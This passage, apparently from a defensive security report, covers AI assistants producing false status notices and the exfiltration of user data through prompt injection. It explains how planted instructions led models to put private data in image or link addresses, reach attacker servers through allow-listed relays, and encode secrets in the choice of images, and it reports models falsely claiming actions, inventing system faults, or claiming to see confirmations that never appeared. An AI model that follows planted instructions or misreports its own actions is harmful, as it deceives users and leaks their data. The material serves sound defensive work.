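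In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) tested what happens when a model gets a job without a description of its limits. Eight models without tools acted as assistants in places such as a water park, a bar and a restaurant, across 13,600 sessions. Lee counted replies in which a model claimed or offered to do something it could not do, such as calling the police.

In one scenario, two restaurant customers argued over a table in front of the assistant. Seven of the eight models claimed or offered to perform an impossible action in at least 86% of sessions. When a single customer described the dispute, the rate was 17% or lower for every model except Llama, which reached 73%. Most assistants talk to one person at a time, so the lower rates better reflect ordinary use. But another one-person scenario, about a poolside seat, produced rates of 57% to 100% in Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok.

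Lee suggests that a model infers its powers from its role, since a real water-park employee could call for help. Rates were much lower, often zero, in scenarios about violence between partners, and Lee attributes this to safety training that teaches models to refer people to real services. The explanation is plausible but untested. Each scenario had only one wording. Lee's count also included offers, such as asking whether to call the staff, which are less misleading than claiming to have called them.

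A model under pressure to explain a failure can produce something closer to a system notice. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes tests in which a model playing a bank's loan officer blamed a delay between two internal systems. Another, playing a compliance officer, reported that a service was unresponsive and that the user's request was in a queue. The models had made up these faults. A customer would have little reason to doubt them, because banks have such systems and those systems do fail.

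A false status report may also come from a fault in the product. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) describes a customer-service conversation in which the model Muse Glimmer 30B produced seven consecutive replies announcing a look-up or check, but no tool ran. The benchmark's software ran a tool only if the model wrote a particular marker. The researchers point out that the model may have requested a tool in another form, which the software discarded. If so, the announcements reflected real requests, and retraining the model would be the wrong fix.

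### Real reporting buttons and tests

Brooks needed a way to report the conversation that did not depend on the model's claims, such as a reporting button in the platform controls. The product's code sends the report and then displays a confirmation outside the reply area, with a reference number that support staff can look up. The model only has to direct the user to the button. Someone also has to read the reports, or the confirmation will be little better than ChatGPT's promise.

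Developers could instead give the model a tool for filing reports. This would help users who cannot find the button, but the product, not the model, should still display the confirmation, and only after the report has arrived. Otherwise the user sees the same confirmation whether or not the tool worked.

Lee recommends telling models the limits of their role. A developer might state that the assistant cannot contact staff, see account records or change a subscription, and name the control to use for each. The advice is easy to follow, but Lee did not compare the same scenario with and without such a statement, so its effect is unknown.

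The developer can measure that effect directly by listing what the product can and cannot do, asking the assistant for each item, and comparing its answers with the product's logs. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, separates three errors that such a test should record:

- The model claims an action that does not appear in the log.
- The model claims to have finished a task when the evidence shows otherwise.
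- The model believes that a tool can do something it cannot.

The log has to come from the product, because the model's account of its work can be false. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button and then claimed to see a confirmation that had never appeared. The agent then added the unconfirmed bookings to a real calendar, so a tester who looked only at the calendar would have found events that seemed to support the false claim.

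A test that uses only short, polite questions will miss some failures. Brooks got his most detailed false assurance after asking for proof, deep into a very long conversation, so the test should include follow-up questions, distressed users and long chats. It should also include requests that the product can fulfil, because an assistant that always says it has no powers would pass a test for false claims while leaving users unaware of a working reporting button.

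## How much to leave to the model and to filters

In the running example, the best result for the user is a summary with no account warning. The model might produce one by ignoring the instruction hidden in the page. A filter might also catch the instruction before the model reads it, or the warning before the user does. Either defense would also stop false notices that display rules can't, such as the Gemini warning that consisted only of words and a phone number.

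### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Companies teach models to resist planted instructions by exposing them to attacks during training. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to insert instructions into realistic tasks, then gave Gemini extra training on those tasks so that it learned to carry on with the user's request. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned through self-play, or repeated practice against other models. OpenAI uses this model's attacks to train newer models.

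The training appears to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 18. But OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red, the same approach it had used in training, so Astra may do worse against attacks unlike GPT-Red's.

Cheaper models can offer less protection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for a cheaper model in the same family, which failed about 14 times as often as Astra. A product that moves users to a cheaper model when they reach a usage limit may protect them less, with no change on the screen.

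Training can also reduce false notices that nobody planted, like ChatGPT's promise to escalate Allan Brooks's conversation. OpenAI found that, on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about its work four times as often as Astra. These included false claims that an action was complete or that work was continuing in the background.

Willison quotes Anthropic on a test it commissioned in July 2026 from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm. The firm made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The test covered programming agents, and an attacker has different openings when a model summarizes a web page. The sample is also small. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent and made on a single model, a true success rate of 0.4% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

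### An open competition

In company tests, the company or its contractor chooses the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

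Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent email, and let the participant write one piece of the material the agent would read. The attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of this in the agent's final reply. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results. The number of successful attacks kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

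Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Companies have also replaced most of the models since. The researchers later tried 2,679 of the winning attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, and 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition mainly scored actions, and in most scenarios a visible trace in the reply counted against the attacker. With a false notice, however, the attacker wants the user to read it. A model that resists harmful actions well could therefore still be fairly easy to manipulate into writing a false notice. Nobody has published a comparable rate for false notices.

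### Many attempts at a low rate

Even if assistants failed only 0.21% of the time, about 21 of every 10,000 people an attacker emailed would see the false notice. An attacker with a single target would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 independent attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports a test from Anthropic's February 2026 system card in which, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been almost 100%, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%, still more than half.

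The average can also make an attack look less reliable than it is. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The low success rate per attempt comes largely from failed drafts. An attacker can test drafts on their own account and send only the one that works, so once someone receives the attack, the chance that it succeeds may be closer to one in two than one in 200.

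Tests that start from proven attacks therefore better reflect what a determined attacker can do. OpenAI also tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability also depends on how often attackers try and what the product lets a successful attack do.

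### Filters before and after the model

An input filter scores a page or email for planted instructions before the model reads it. An output filter scores the reply before the user sees it, and can in principle also catch notices the model made up itself. Output filtering is harder because a false account warning can look just like an accurate summary of a real one. Most assistants also display a reply while the model is still writing it, so an output filter must either delay the reply or remove text the user may already have read.

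Google protects Gemini with classifiers, which are models that sort content into safe and suspicious. It also gives the main model security reminders, removes suspicious links, asks users to confirm certain actions, and notifies them when it has stopped something.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains how Google keeps its defences against indirect prompt injection current for Gmail, Docs and its other office software. Staff, automated attackers and outside researchers find new attacks, and software generates variations on them. Google retrains its classifiers on some of the variations and tests the classifiers on the rest. It also runs simulated attacks with and without each defence to measure what that defence adds. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates, so outsiders can't compare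 Gemini with Astra or Claude on this evidence.

Even a well-maintained classifier can miss an attack written to get past it. Willison describes how researchers bypassed the classifier in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025.

According to Google, when Gemini detects malicious content in a user's email or files, it warns the user of a security risk and either answers without the malicious part or uses none of the content. Leaving out one malicious email keeps an inbox summary useful, but the user needs to know which email is missing. If one such email can block the whole summary, anyone who knows the user's address can stop the feature from working by sending one.

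This warning is a security notice inside an AI product, which is what an attacker would want to copy. The product's code should therefore display it in the platform controls. If the model wrote the warning in its reply, users would learn to expect real security notices there.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 contain a false notice. An output filter catches 95% of the false notices and wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. These numbers are invented, but a filter with these error rates would sound accurate.

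The filter catches 95 of the 100 false notices. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 replies without one, or 9,999. That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95 (0.9%) are correct. At two minutes each, checking them all would take staff about 336 hours.

Because false notices are rare, even a filter that seldom flags honest replies can produce mostly false alarms. If a fraction *p* of replies contain a false notice, and the filter catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If *p* is one in 10,000 and *s* is 95%, the filter can wrongly flag only about one honest reply in 10,500 for half its alarms to be right.

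The developer can instead apply the filter only to replies with a rarer combination of features, such as an account warning plus a link to an outside site. Suppose 2,000 of the million replies have both, including 80 of the 100 false notices. The filter catches 76 false notices and wrongly flags about 19 honest replies, so 80% of the replies it flags are false notices.

That result is probably too optimistic, because the honest replies in this group include summaries of real security emails, which the filter is most likely to flag by mistake. The last row of the table shows what happens if it wrongly flags 10% of them.

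| Replies that the filter checks | False notices caught | Honest replies flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 1,000,000 | 95 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The 2,000 with an account warning and an outside link | 76 of 100 | 19 | 80% |
| The same 2,000, with 10% of honest replies flagged | 76 of 100 | 192 | 28% |

The narrower trigger also misses 24 false notices instead of five. Twenty of the 24 never reach the filter because they lack one of the two features the trigger requires. The Gemini warning with a phone number would also lack one, and attackers who learned of the trigger would write more notices like it.

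The product's response to an alarm should depend on how often alarms are right. If only 0.9% are right, blocking every flagged reply would block about 105 legitimate replies for each false notice stopped. Making the links in flagged replies unclickable would do much less harm, because users could still read the answers. If 80% are right, holding back flagged replies might be reasonable.

### Treating the output as the attacker's

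*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) assumes that once text controlled by an attacker enters a model, the attacker can make the model output anything. The design therefore has to remain safe even when the model fails completely to resist an attack.

The system is for agents that use websites. Before the agent sees a page, software replaces reviews, comments and other text that the site's owner cannot vouch for with labelled blanks. If the agent needs something from a blank, it asks a second, isolated model, which reads the hidden text and may answer only with true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. If a forum post claims that the user's session has expired and gives an address for signing in again, a true-or-false answer can't pass that text to the agent.

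On ten test websites, agents completed about as many tasks with the masking as without it, but cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. The researchers also strengthened attacks from an existing benchmark, and none succeeded. An attacker can still make the second model give a wrong answer of the right type, such as "false" instead of "true". The guarantee also depends on correct labels for outside text. When a model worked out the labels, it missed none of the groups of outside text on Reddit, but about 6% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, a site for sharing code.

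The method does not fit the running example well, because the user wants a summary, which is free text. For tasks like this, Nikolić and colleagues let the second model return text if the user approves it first. They assume the user will not approve anything malicious. User approval is a reasonable safeguard for an agent, but it does little against false notices, because they are meant to deceive the same user who approves the text.

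The assumption is still useful. A product can't determine with certainty whether a page contains an attack, but it can record when it gives the model a page. It could then treat every later reply as if the page's author might have written it. Nikolić and colleagues suggest a similar "untrusted mode", in which the agent may read outside text but loses some of its powers. In a chat product, the reply might appear in full but load no outside images and offer fewer live links. The restrictions should last for the rest of the conversation, because the page's text usually stays in the model's input.

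The main objection is that assistants now read outside text all the time. If every web search triggered untrusted mode, that mode would become the norm, and users who want working links to sources would be inconvenienced every day. The restrictions therefore have to be ones that people can tolerate in ordinary use.

### Where to use a fixed rule

Methods that are only probably right are good enough when a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it. A developer can reasonably use test scores to choose a model, or a filter to select replies for staff to review. A filter can also leave a suspicious email out of a summary, provided the user can see that the email was left out and can open it.

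A fixed rule is better when one failure does lasting harm or when an attacker can keep trying. Both apply to sending private data to an outside server. Developers should therefore decide in advance which servers the browser may contact for images and which addresses may become live links, and apply those limits however harmless a reply looks. They should also never let the model's output appear in the platform controls.

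The rule must also work when the attacker knows it. Gavish counts "point fixes", such as blocking text that matches a newly discovered attack, among Google's deterministic defences. Google can deploy them faster than it can retrain a model, so they are valuable in an emergency, but an attacker can get round them by changing the wording. A list of permitted image servers does not depend on recognising the attack, so changing the wording does not get round it.

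The wording of a model's reply remains probabilistic. If a reply says that a new device has signed in to the user's account, software could check this against the platform's records, but it would first have to detect the claim, and it will sometimes miss one. The product therefore needs to label the reply as the model's work even when no filter has flagged it.

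## Images that load by themselves

Browsers request images as soon as they appear in a reply, before anyone can judge the reply, so images need a fixed rule. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a 2023 report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an early case. Rehberger put instructions in the text of a web page, though a comment or an advertisement could also have carried them. A user with the page open began chatting with Bing Chat. Two turns later, the model added an image whose address contained a short summary of the page and the conversation, plus a secret from further down the page. When the browser requested the image, it sent all of this to Rehberger's server.

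Image exfiltration is the usual form of zero-click attack. Web servers commonly log the addresses that browsers request, so the attacker needs only an ordinary server.

Rehberger reported the flaw on April 8, 2023, and Microsoft told him on June 15 that it had deployed a fix. As far as he could tell, the fix relied partly on a content security policy, which is a set of rules a site sends to the browser about where images, scripts and other content may come from. Bing Chat's policy allowed images from only four Microsoft addresses. The model could still write an image link containing private data, but the browser would not request the image from any other server.

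### Three conditions for a leak

An attacker can steal data this way only if three conditions hold:

- The model can reach private data, such as email, saved preferences or the conversation itself.
- The model reads text that an outsider wrote.
- The product gives the data a way out.

Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three.

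For most assistants, the outgoing channel is the easiest to remove. An email assistant has to read private messages, many of them written by outsiders, but it can summarise them without loading images from strangers' servers. In *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 Embrace The Red account of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, Rehberger calls the outgoing channel the only one of the three that a company can realistically control.

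Blocking images does not prevent every leak. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, from the security company Tenable, describes how Gemini's defences against image leaks did not cover the tool it used to open web pages. Tenable's researchers could get that tool to request a web address containing the user's saved information and location. Google has since changed the tool.

### What an image request reveals without a secret

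As in Permiso's ChatGPhish demonstration, an image request reveals the user's network address, the browser type and the time, even when the image's address contains no private text. The network address often indicates the user's rough location or employer. If the attacker uses a different image address for each target, the request also shows which target opened the reply, the same way marketers use tiny images in emails to record who has read them.

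If the reply in the running example also contained an invisible image, the attacker would know within seconds that the false account warning was on the user's screen. The attacker could then time a phone call to that moment and pretend to be from the platform's security team.

The platform can hide some of these details by fetching outside images through its own server. GitHub's *Proxying User Images* gives privacy as one reason for doing this, because outside services then receive no information about the user's browser. They can still see when GitHub's server requests the image. If the server fetches the image only when a user opens the page, the timing reveals the visit, but later visits need no new request if the server keeps a copy.

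### Five ways to handle outside images

The table compares five measures, and a product can combine several of them. An allow-list contains the only addresses from which the renderer may load content. A content security policy can contain the same addresses, but the browser enforces it, so it still works when the renderer fails to check an image.

| Measure | What it stops | What can still leak | Cost to the user |
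|---|---|---|---|
| Show no outside images | All requests for outside images | Data sent through links, tools or other kinds of content | No photos, charts or logos from the web |
| Allow-list in the renderer | Images from unlisted servers, if the renderer recognises every way of writing an image | Anything that a listed server records or forwards | Images stay missing until someone lists their server |
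| Content security policy | Requests to unlisted servers, including for images that the renderer overlooked | Anything that a listed server records or forwards, and content types that the policy leaves open | The same missing images |
| Fetch through the platform's server | Exposure of the user's network address and browser type | The time of the request and, unless the server restricts addresses, any text in them | Occasional broken images, and the platform learns what the user views |
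| Load only addresses already known to be public | Private text newly written into an address | Network details, the time, and small amounts of data through the choice of address | Warnings or missing images for new and obscure pages |

In June 2024, GitHub fixed a flaw in Copilot Chat, its assistant for programmers, by using an allow-list to block Markdown images from untrusted domains, Willison reports in *GitHub Copilot Chat*. Willison had already recorded the same flaw in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM.

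Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a stricter rule for Gemini, under which software checks the Markdown in each reply and does not display images with outside addresses. The security company Checkmarx compared Gemini and Copilot Chat in *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* and also concluded that this stops leaks through images, but not leaks that need a click on a link.

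But the rule did not protect every product called Gemini. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes an attack that used hidden text in a shared document, calendar event or email. When an employee ran an ordinary search, Gemini Enterprise looked up confidential material and put it in the address of an outside image. Google has fixed the flaw. A company with several assistants needs to know which of them use its image rule, and it can't learn this from a policy document.

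Fetching images through the platform's server does not by itself keep private text from leaving. If the server fetches any address the model writes, it will pass on any stolen text in that address. GitHub prevents this with signatures. When someone saves a document that contains an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with one on its own server and adds a code that only GitHub can produce. The server fetches the image only if the code is valid, and a model that writes a new address cannot produce a valid code for it.

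OpenAI checks the whole address instead of the site's name. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate program crawls the public web, without access to anyone's conversations, and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT may load a recorded address automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain something a user just typed. If the address is not on record, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user before opening it.

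OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, so a check on the first site may miss the final destination. A short list also produces frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them. Both are good reasons for an assistant that searches the whole web, but they apply less to a company's internal assistant, which may need images from only two or three servers.

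Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* traces the public-address rule to a check that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2023. Rehberger found ways to bypass that check, and OpenAI had left it out of the Mac and iPhone apps. The company strengthened it around August 2025.

OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents private data from leaking unnoticed in a web address. A public image can pass the check, and loading it can still reveal the user's IP address to the image's owner. This may be why the images Permiso planted still loaded in May 2026, four months after OpenAI described the rule.

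### Trusted servers that forwarded the data

An allow-list works only if data sent to a listed server stays there. It didn't in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. Ravia (2025) reports how researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, then put private data into the address of an image.

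Microsoft had three relevant defences. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the email was worded as a request to its human recipient. A filter removed external links and images from replies, but it recognised only one of the ways to write them in Markdown. The content security policy blocked images from unknown servers but allowed every Microsoft Teams address, including one that would fetch any other address on request. The browser could therefore send its request to that permitted address, and Microsoft's server would pass it on to the attacker's server.

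The policy Ravia published contained 29 different entries, compared with four for Bing Chat in 2023. Fourteen of the 29 were listed twice, which is harmless in itself but suggests that nobody was reviewing the list closely. The researchers found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, though it worked only if the victim first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

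Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

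Reddy and Gujral also assess which defences would have stopped each step. They expect that a strict content security policy, or a server that fetches only signed addresses, would prevent both the automatic request and the relay. They expect that the leak would still happen if the product only marked outside text for the model or monitored outgoing data. They ran no experiments and based these judgements on the published description. The policy needs to be strict because Copilot already had one during EchoLeak, and it failed because of one entry.

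A server on the allowlist can also leak data without forwarding it. Willison describes a flaw in Superhuman, an email program whose policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same domain, and a form can store text included in a URL. An attacker could create a form and have the assistant send it the contents of dozens of private emails. The domain belonged to Google and worked as intended, but any Google customer could collect data there. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

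### A trusted domain that had lapsed

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, kept a domain in its policy after the domain's registration expired. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security company Noma found the domain for sale for as little as $5. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on July 28, 2025.

The attacker wrote instructions in the description field of a public web form that prospective customers use to contact a company. When an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, about the enquiry, the agent also looked up other customers' details and put them in the address of an image on the lapsed domain. The browser allowed the request because the domain was still on the list of allowed domains. Willison (2025) notes in *ForcedLeak* that the researchers registered the domain and confirmed that customer data reached their server.

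Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its policy. From September 8, 2025, it also stopped its agents from producing links to any address that the customer's administrator had not listed as trusted. In its alert to customers, Salesforce described this as an extra layer of defence for cases where planted instructions had already succeeded.

Administrators must now list every outside domain their agents need or face disruptions, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. A newer product, Agentforce Coworker, removes addresses from its replies by default, so Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators who have connected a service such as Google Drive to add that service's address.

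The example address in those instructions is docs.google.com, the same domain that caused the leak in Superhuman. An administrator may have good reason to allow links to it, since employees need to open their documents, but they don't need the browser to load images from it automatically. PromptArmor explains that administrators can allow a domain on the Salesforce settings page while blocking images from it, and recommends doing so unless the agent must show them. It also advises against wildcard entries, which allow every address under a domain, for sites where outsiders can publish.

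### Images displayed before the check

Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data again in 2026, partly because a defence ran too late. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when the user clicked a link to a real Microsoft address. The link opened Copilot's search page and supplied the attacker's instructions as the search request. Copilot then automatically searched the user's mail and wrote an image whose address contained what it found.

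Microsoft had anticipated harmful HTML in Copilot's replies and converted it to plain text, which the browser would not act on, but only after the reply was complete. Copilot displays its replies while it is still writing them, so the browser briefly treated the image as real and requested it. That request sent the data out before the software converted the image to text.

The content security policy should still have stopped the request, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. Bing's server passed the request, including the stolen text, to the researchers' server. Ravia's list, published a year earlier, already included Bing, so anyone who checked it for other relays after EchoLeak could have found this one.

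Microsoft classed the flaw as critical and has fixed it. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports lower numerical scores, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. Varonis advises developers to clean content as it is displayed and to review their lists for any server that fetches addresses on a user's behalf. In practice, the renderer has to hold back each image until it has received and checked the complete address. The text can keep appearing meanwhile, so users would hardly notice the delay.

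### Approved images that spelled out a secret

GitHub's signatures prevent a model from inventing an image address that works, but Legit Security's *CamoLeak* showed in 2025 that images could still leak private data. The attack targeted Copilot Chat on GitHub's website, which could read a user's private code. The attacker obtained valid signed addresses for a set of images in advance and included them in text that Copilot would read. Copilot then displayed some of those images in an order that depended on the private data, so the sequence of requests revealed the data even though each address was fixed and harmless.

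The choice between image addresses can carry new information even when each address is fixed in advance, which GitHub had assumed was impossible. If the model can choose among *k* images, each request carries up to log₂ *k* bits, and *n* requests carry up to *n* log₂ *k*. With 32 images, each request can carry five bits. Four requests can then carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million possibilities, which covers every six-digit sign-in code.

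A limit of four images per reply would make it very slow to steal a file of source code, but it would not protect a sign-in code. By August 14, 2025, GitHub had turned off images in Copilot Chat completely instead of trying to find a safe limit.

OpenAI's public-address rule has the same weakness, since a model can choose among addresses that were already public. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper. He suggests that the product keep a copy of each item it loads, or refuse to request the same address twice in one session. An attacker would then need many more public addresses to send the same amount of data. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already does either.

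The tool that Claude uses to read web pages had a version of this problem. Claude could not open addresses it made up, but it could open links on a page it had already read. According to Willison, the researcher Ayush Paul built a site on which Claude's choice of links disclosed a user's name, home city and employer. These details are enough to address someone by name in a fraudulent message. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

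### Content other than images

Browsers also load fonts, style sheets and background pictures without a click, and a content security policy has separate rules for several of these. In Embrace The Red's tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a filter removed ordinary images from an HTML preview, but a font with private data in its address still loaded. The policy was looser for fonts than for images. Microsoft resolved the problem on March 5, 2026. A developer who restricts images should therefore also set the default for all other content to "none" and permit only what the page needs.

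Rehberger also found that the policy listed different servers for Copilot in Excel, in SharePoint and on its own page, because the browser applies the policy of whichever site contains the assistant. Some entries pointed to test servers, and a few seemed to include the names of individual employees. A company that offers its assistant as a panel for other websites cannot assume that those sites have a suitable policy. It can keep the panel in a separate frame with its own policy, or have the renderer remove outside images before the host page receives the reply.

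A reply may also go to a chat program such as Slack or Telegram, which automatically fetches a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor points out that a link can then leak data as soon as the message arrives, without the click it would normally need. It found that OpenClaw, an AI agent, was exposed to this by default when people used it through Telegram. Willison (2024) explains that developers can turn off previews for messages their assistant posts to Slack.

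Email can cause the same problem. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Only the user received these messages, but they could contain images from outside servers, which loaded when the user opened the message. The product that writes the text and the product that displays it both need a rule for outside images, and in a large company different teams may be responsible for each product.

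### Checks on a product

A reviewer can test image loading without private data or planted instructions. They need a small picture at a previously unused address on a server whose log they can read. A developer can feed the renderer a prepared reply containing that picture, so the test doesn't depend on whether the model will write it. An outside reviewer has to get the assistant to include the picture, then check that it did. The reviewer opens the browser's network log before the reply begins and compares it with the server's log afterwards.

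| Browser's log | Test server's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No request | No request | The renderer removed the picture |
| Blocked request | No request | The content security policy stopped it |
| Request to the test server | Request from the reviewer's network address | Nothing stopped it |
| Request to the platform | Request from the platform's server | The platform fetched the picture for the browser |
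| No request | Request from the platform's server | A tool or preview service fetched it separately |

In Checkmarx's demonstration against Copilot Chat, the request reached the outside server even though no picture appeared, so a reviewer should not judge by what the screen shows. Checkmarx reported this to Microsoft in October 2025. Microsoft decided that it was not a security vulnerability because it required several unusual steps by the user, did not work reliably and came with warnings. Those may be fair reasons to give the report a low priority, but a reviewer who finds such a request should still record that it can send data out.

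The browser's log is not sufficient either, because it does not show requests that begin on the platform's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the example of ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have had no record of it. The log also does not reveal a relay such as the one in Bing, because the browser records only an ordinary request to Bing.

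The result can depend on how the test address enters the conversation. Rehberger believes ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of the session if the user typed it. A reviewer who types the test address into the chat might therefore see the picture load and wrongly conclude there is no protection. Putting the address in a document that the assistant reads is a fairer test. Using a well-known picture would also be misleading, because a product that permits public addresses is supposed to load it.

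The reviewer should repeat the test with every image notation the renderer accepts, which the documentation for its Markdown library should list. A developer can handle all the notations at once by applying the rule after the renderer has converted the Markdown, when every image has become the same kind of HTML element. The test should also cover a long reply with the image near the beginning, because the image then has time to load before a check that runs only at the end. The web page, desktop program, phone app and any embedded panel each need a separate run.

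Someone also has to read the allow-list. For each entry, the reviewer needs to know:

- who owns the domain and when its registration expires
- whether outsiders can publish pages, create forms or store files there
- whether any address on it redirects visitors or fetches other addresses
- which feature would stop working without it

If nobody can answer the last question about an entry, that entry is a good candidate for removal. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a practitioner's guide, warns that narrowing an entry from a whole domain to one folder helps less than it seems to, because browsers ignore the folder after a redirect.

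The developer can find out what a strict list would break by first sending the policy in report-only mode. The browser then loads everything as before but reports each request that the policy would have blocked. The same guide recommends leaving this mode on long enough to cover rare tasks, such as quarterly reports, before enforcing the policy. The browser's reports don't show whether a server is safe, so a developer who copies every reported server into the list could approve a relay.

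## Links and QR codes

A content security policy can stop the browser from fetching an image, but it does not stop a user from following a link. Developers also have less reason to remove links than images, because most answers make sense without pictures from the web, but without links, users may be unable to check a source or open the page they asked for.

A link has no effect until the user clicks it, so there is time for the user to notice a problem or for the product to intervene. The click may lead to a deceptive page, as in the running example, or leak private data, as in the Slack AI attack.

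Private data in a link's address does not prove an attack. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car nearby. ChatGPT has information that the user lives in London, so it might link to a car-search site with "London" in the address. The link reveals the user's city to the site, but it also brings up cars nearby. Software that checks only the address cannot distinguish this helpful link from a leak.

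### What a user can check

A link's text can differ from the address it opens. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) describes links that show a familiar brand name or even a complete web address but lead somewhere else.

On a desktop computer, a user can usually see a link's destination by resting the pointer on the link, and on a phone, usually by long-pressing it. The registrable domain is the part to read. It is the name that someone has registered and controls, such as example.com in accounts.example.com. The domain's owner can put almost any words before or after it, including another company's name.

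Some email programs warn the user when a link's text looks like one address but the link leads to another. Veit and colleagues found that look-alike characters can defeat this check. A renderer that shows the real domain beside every link avoids the problem because it does not have to detect deceptive links.

A QR code has no link text, and people cannot read the pattern. Users see the destination only on the phone that scans the code, so they have to check it on a different device, using a different company's software. *Hooked* (Geisler, Pöhn and Hommel, 2024) reports that only about half of the 123 people surveyed knew that criminals could use QR codes for phishing. It also cites an earlier study in which 58% of participants paid attention to the address in the code.

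Geisler and colleagues put up posters with QR codes on a German research campus with about 25,000 staff and students. Over two weeks, 37 people scanned a code and 30 of them entered an email address. The researchers did not count how many people saw the posters, so the low total does not show that most people were cautious. People may trust a code in an assistant's reply more than one on a poster.

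Blocking outside images would have removed the QR code in Permiso's ChatGPhish demonstration, but it would not remove a code in an image the assistant generated. The product can run a QR reader on such images and apply its link rules to any address it finds. If the platform uses QR codes for sign-in, it should show them only in the platform controls.

### Whether people read addresses

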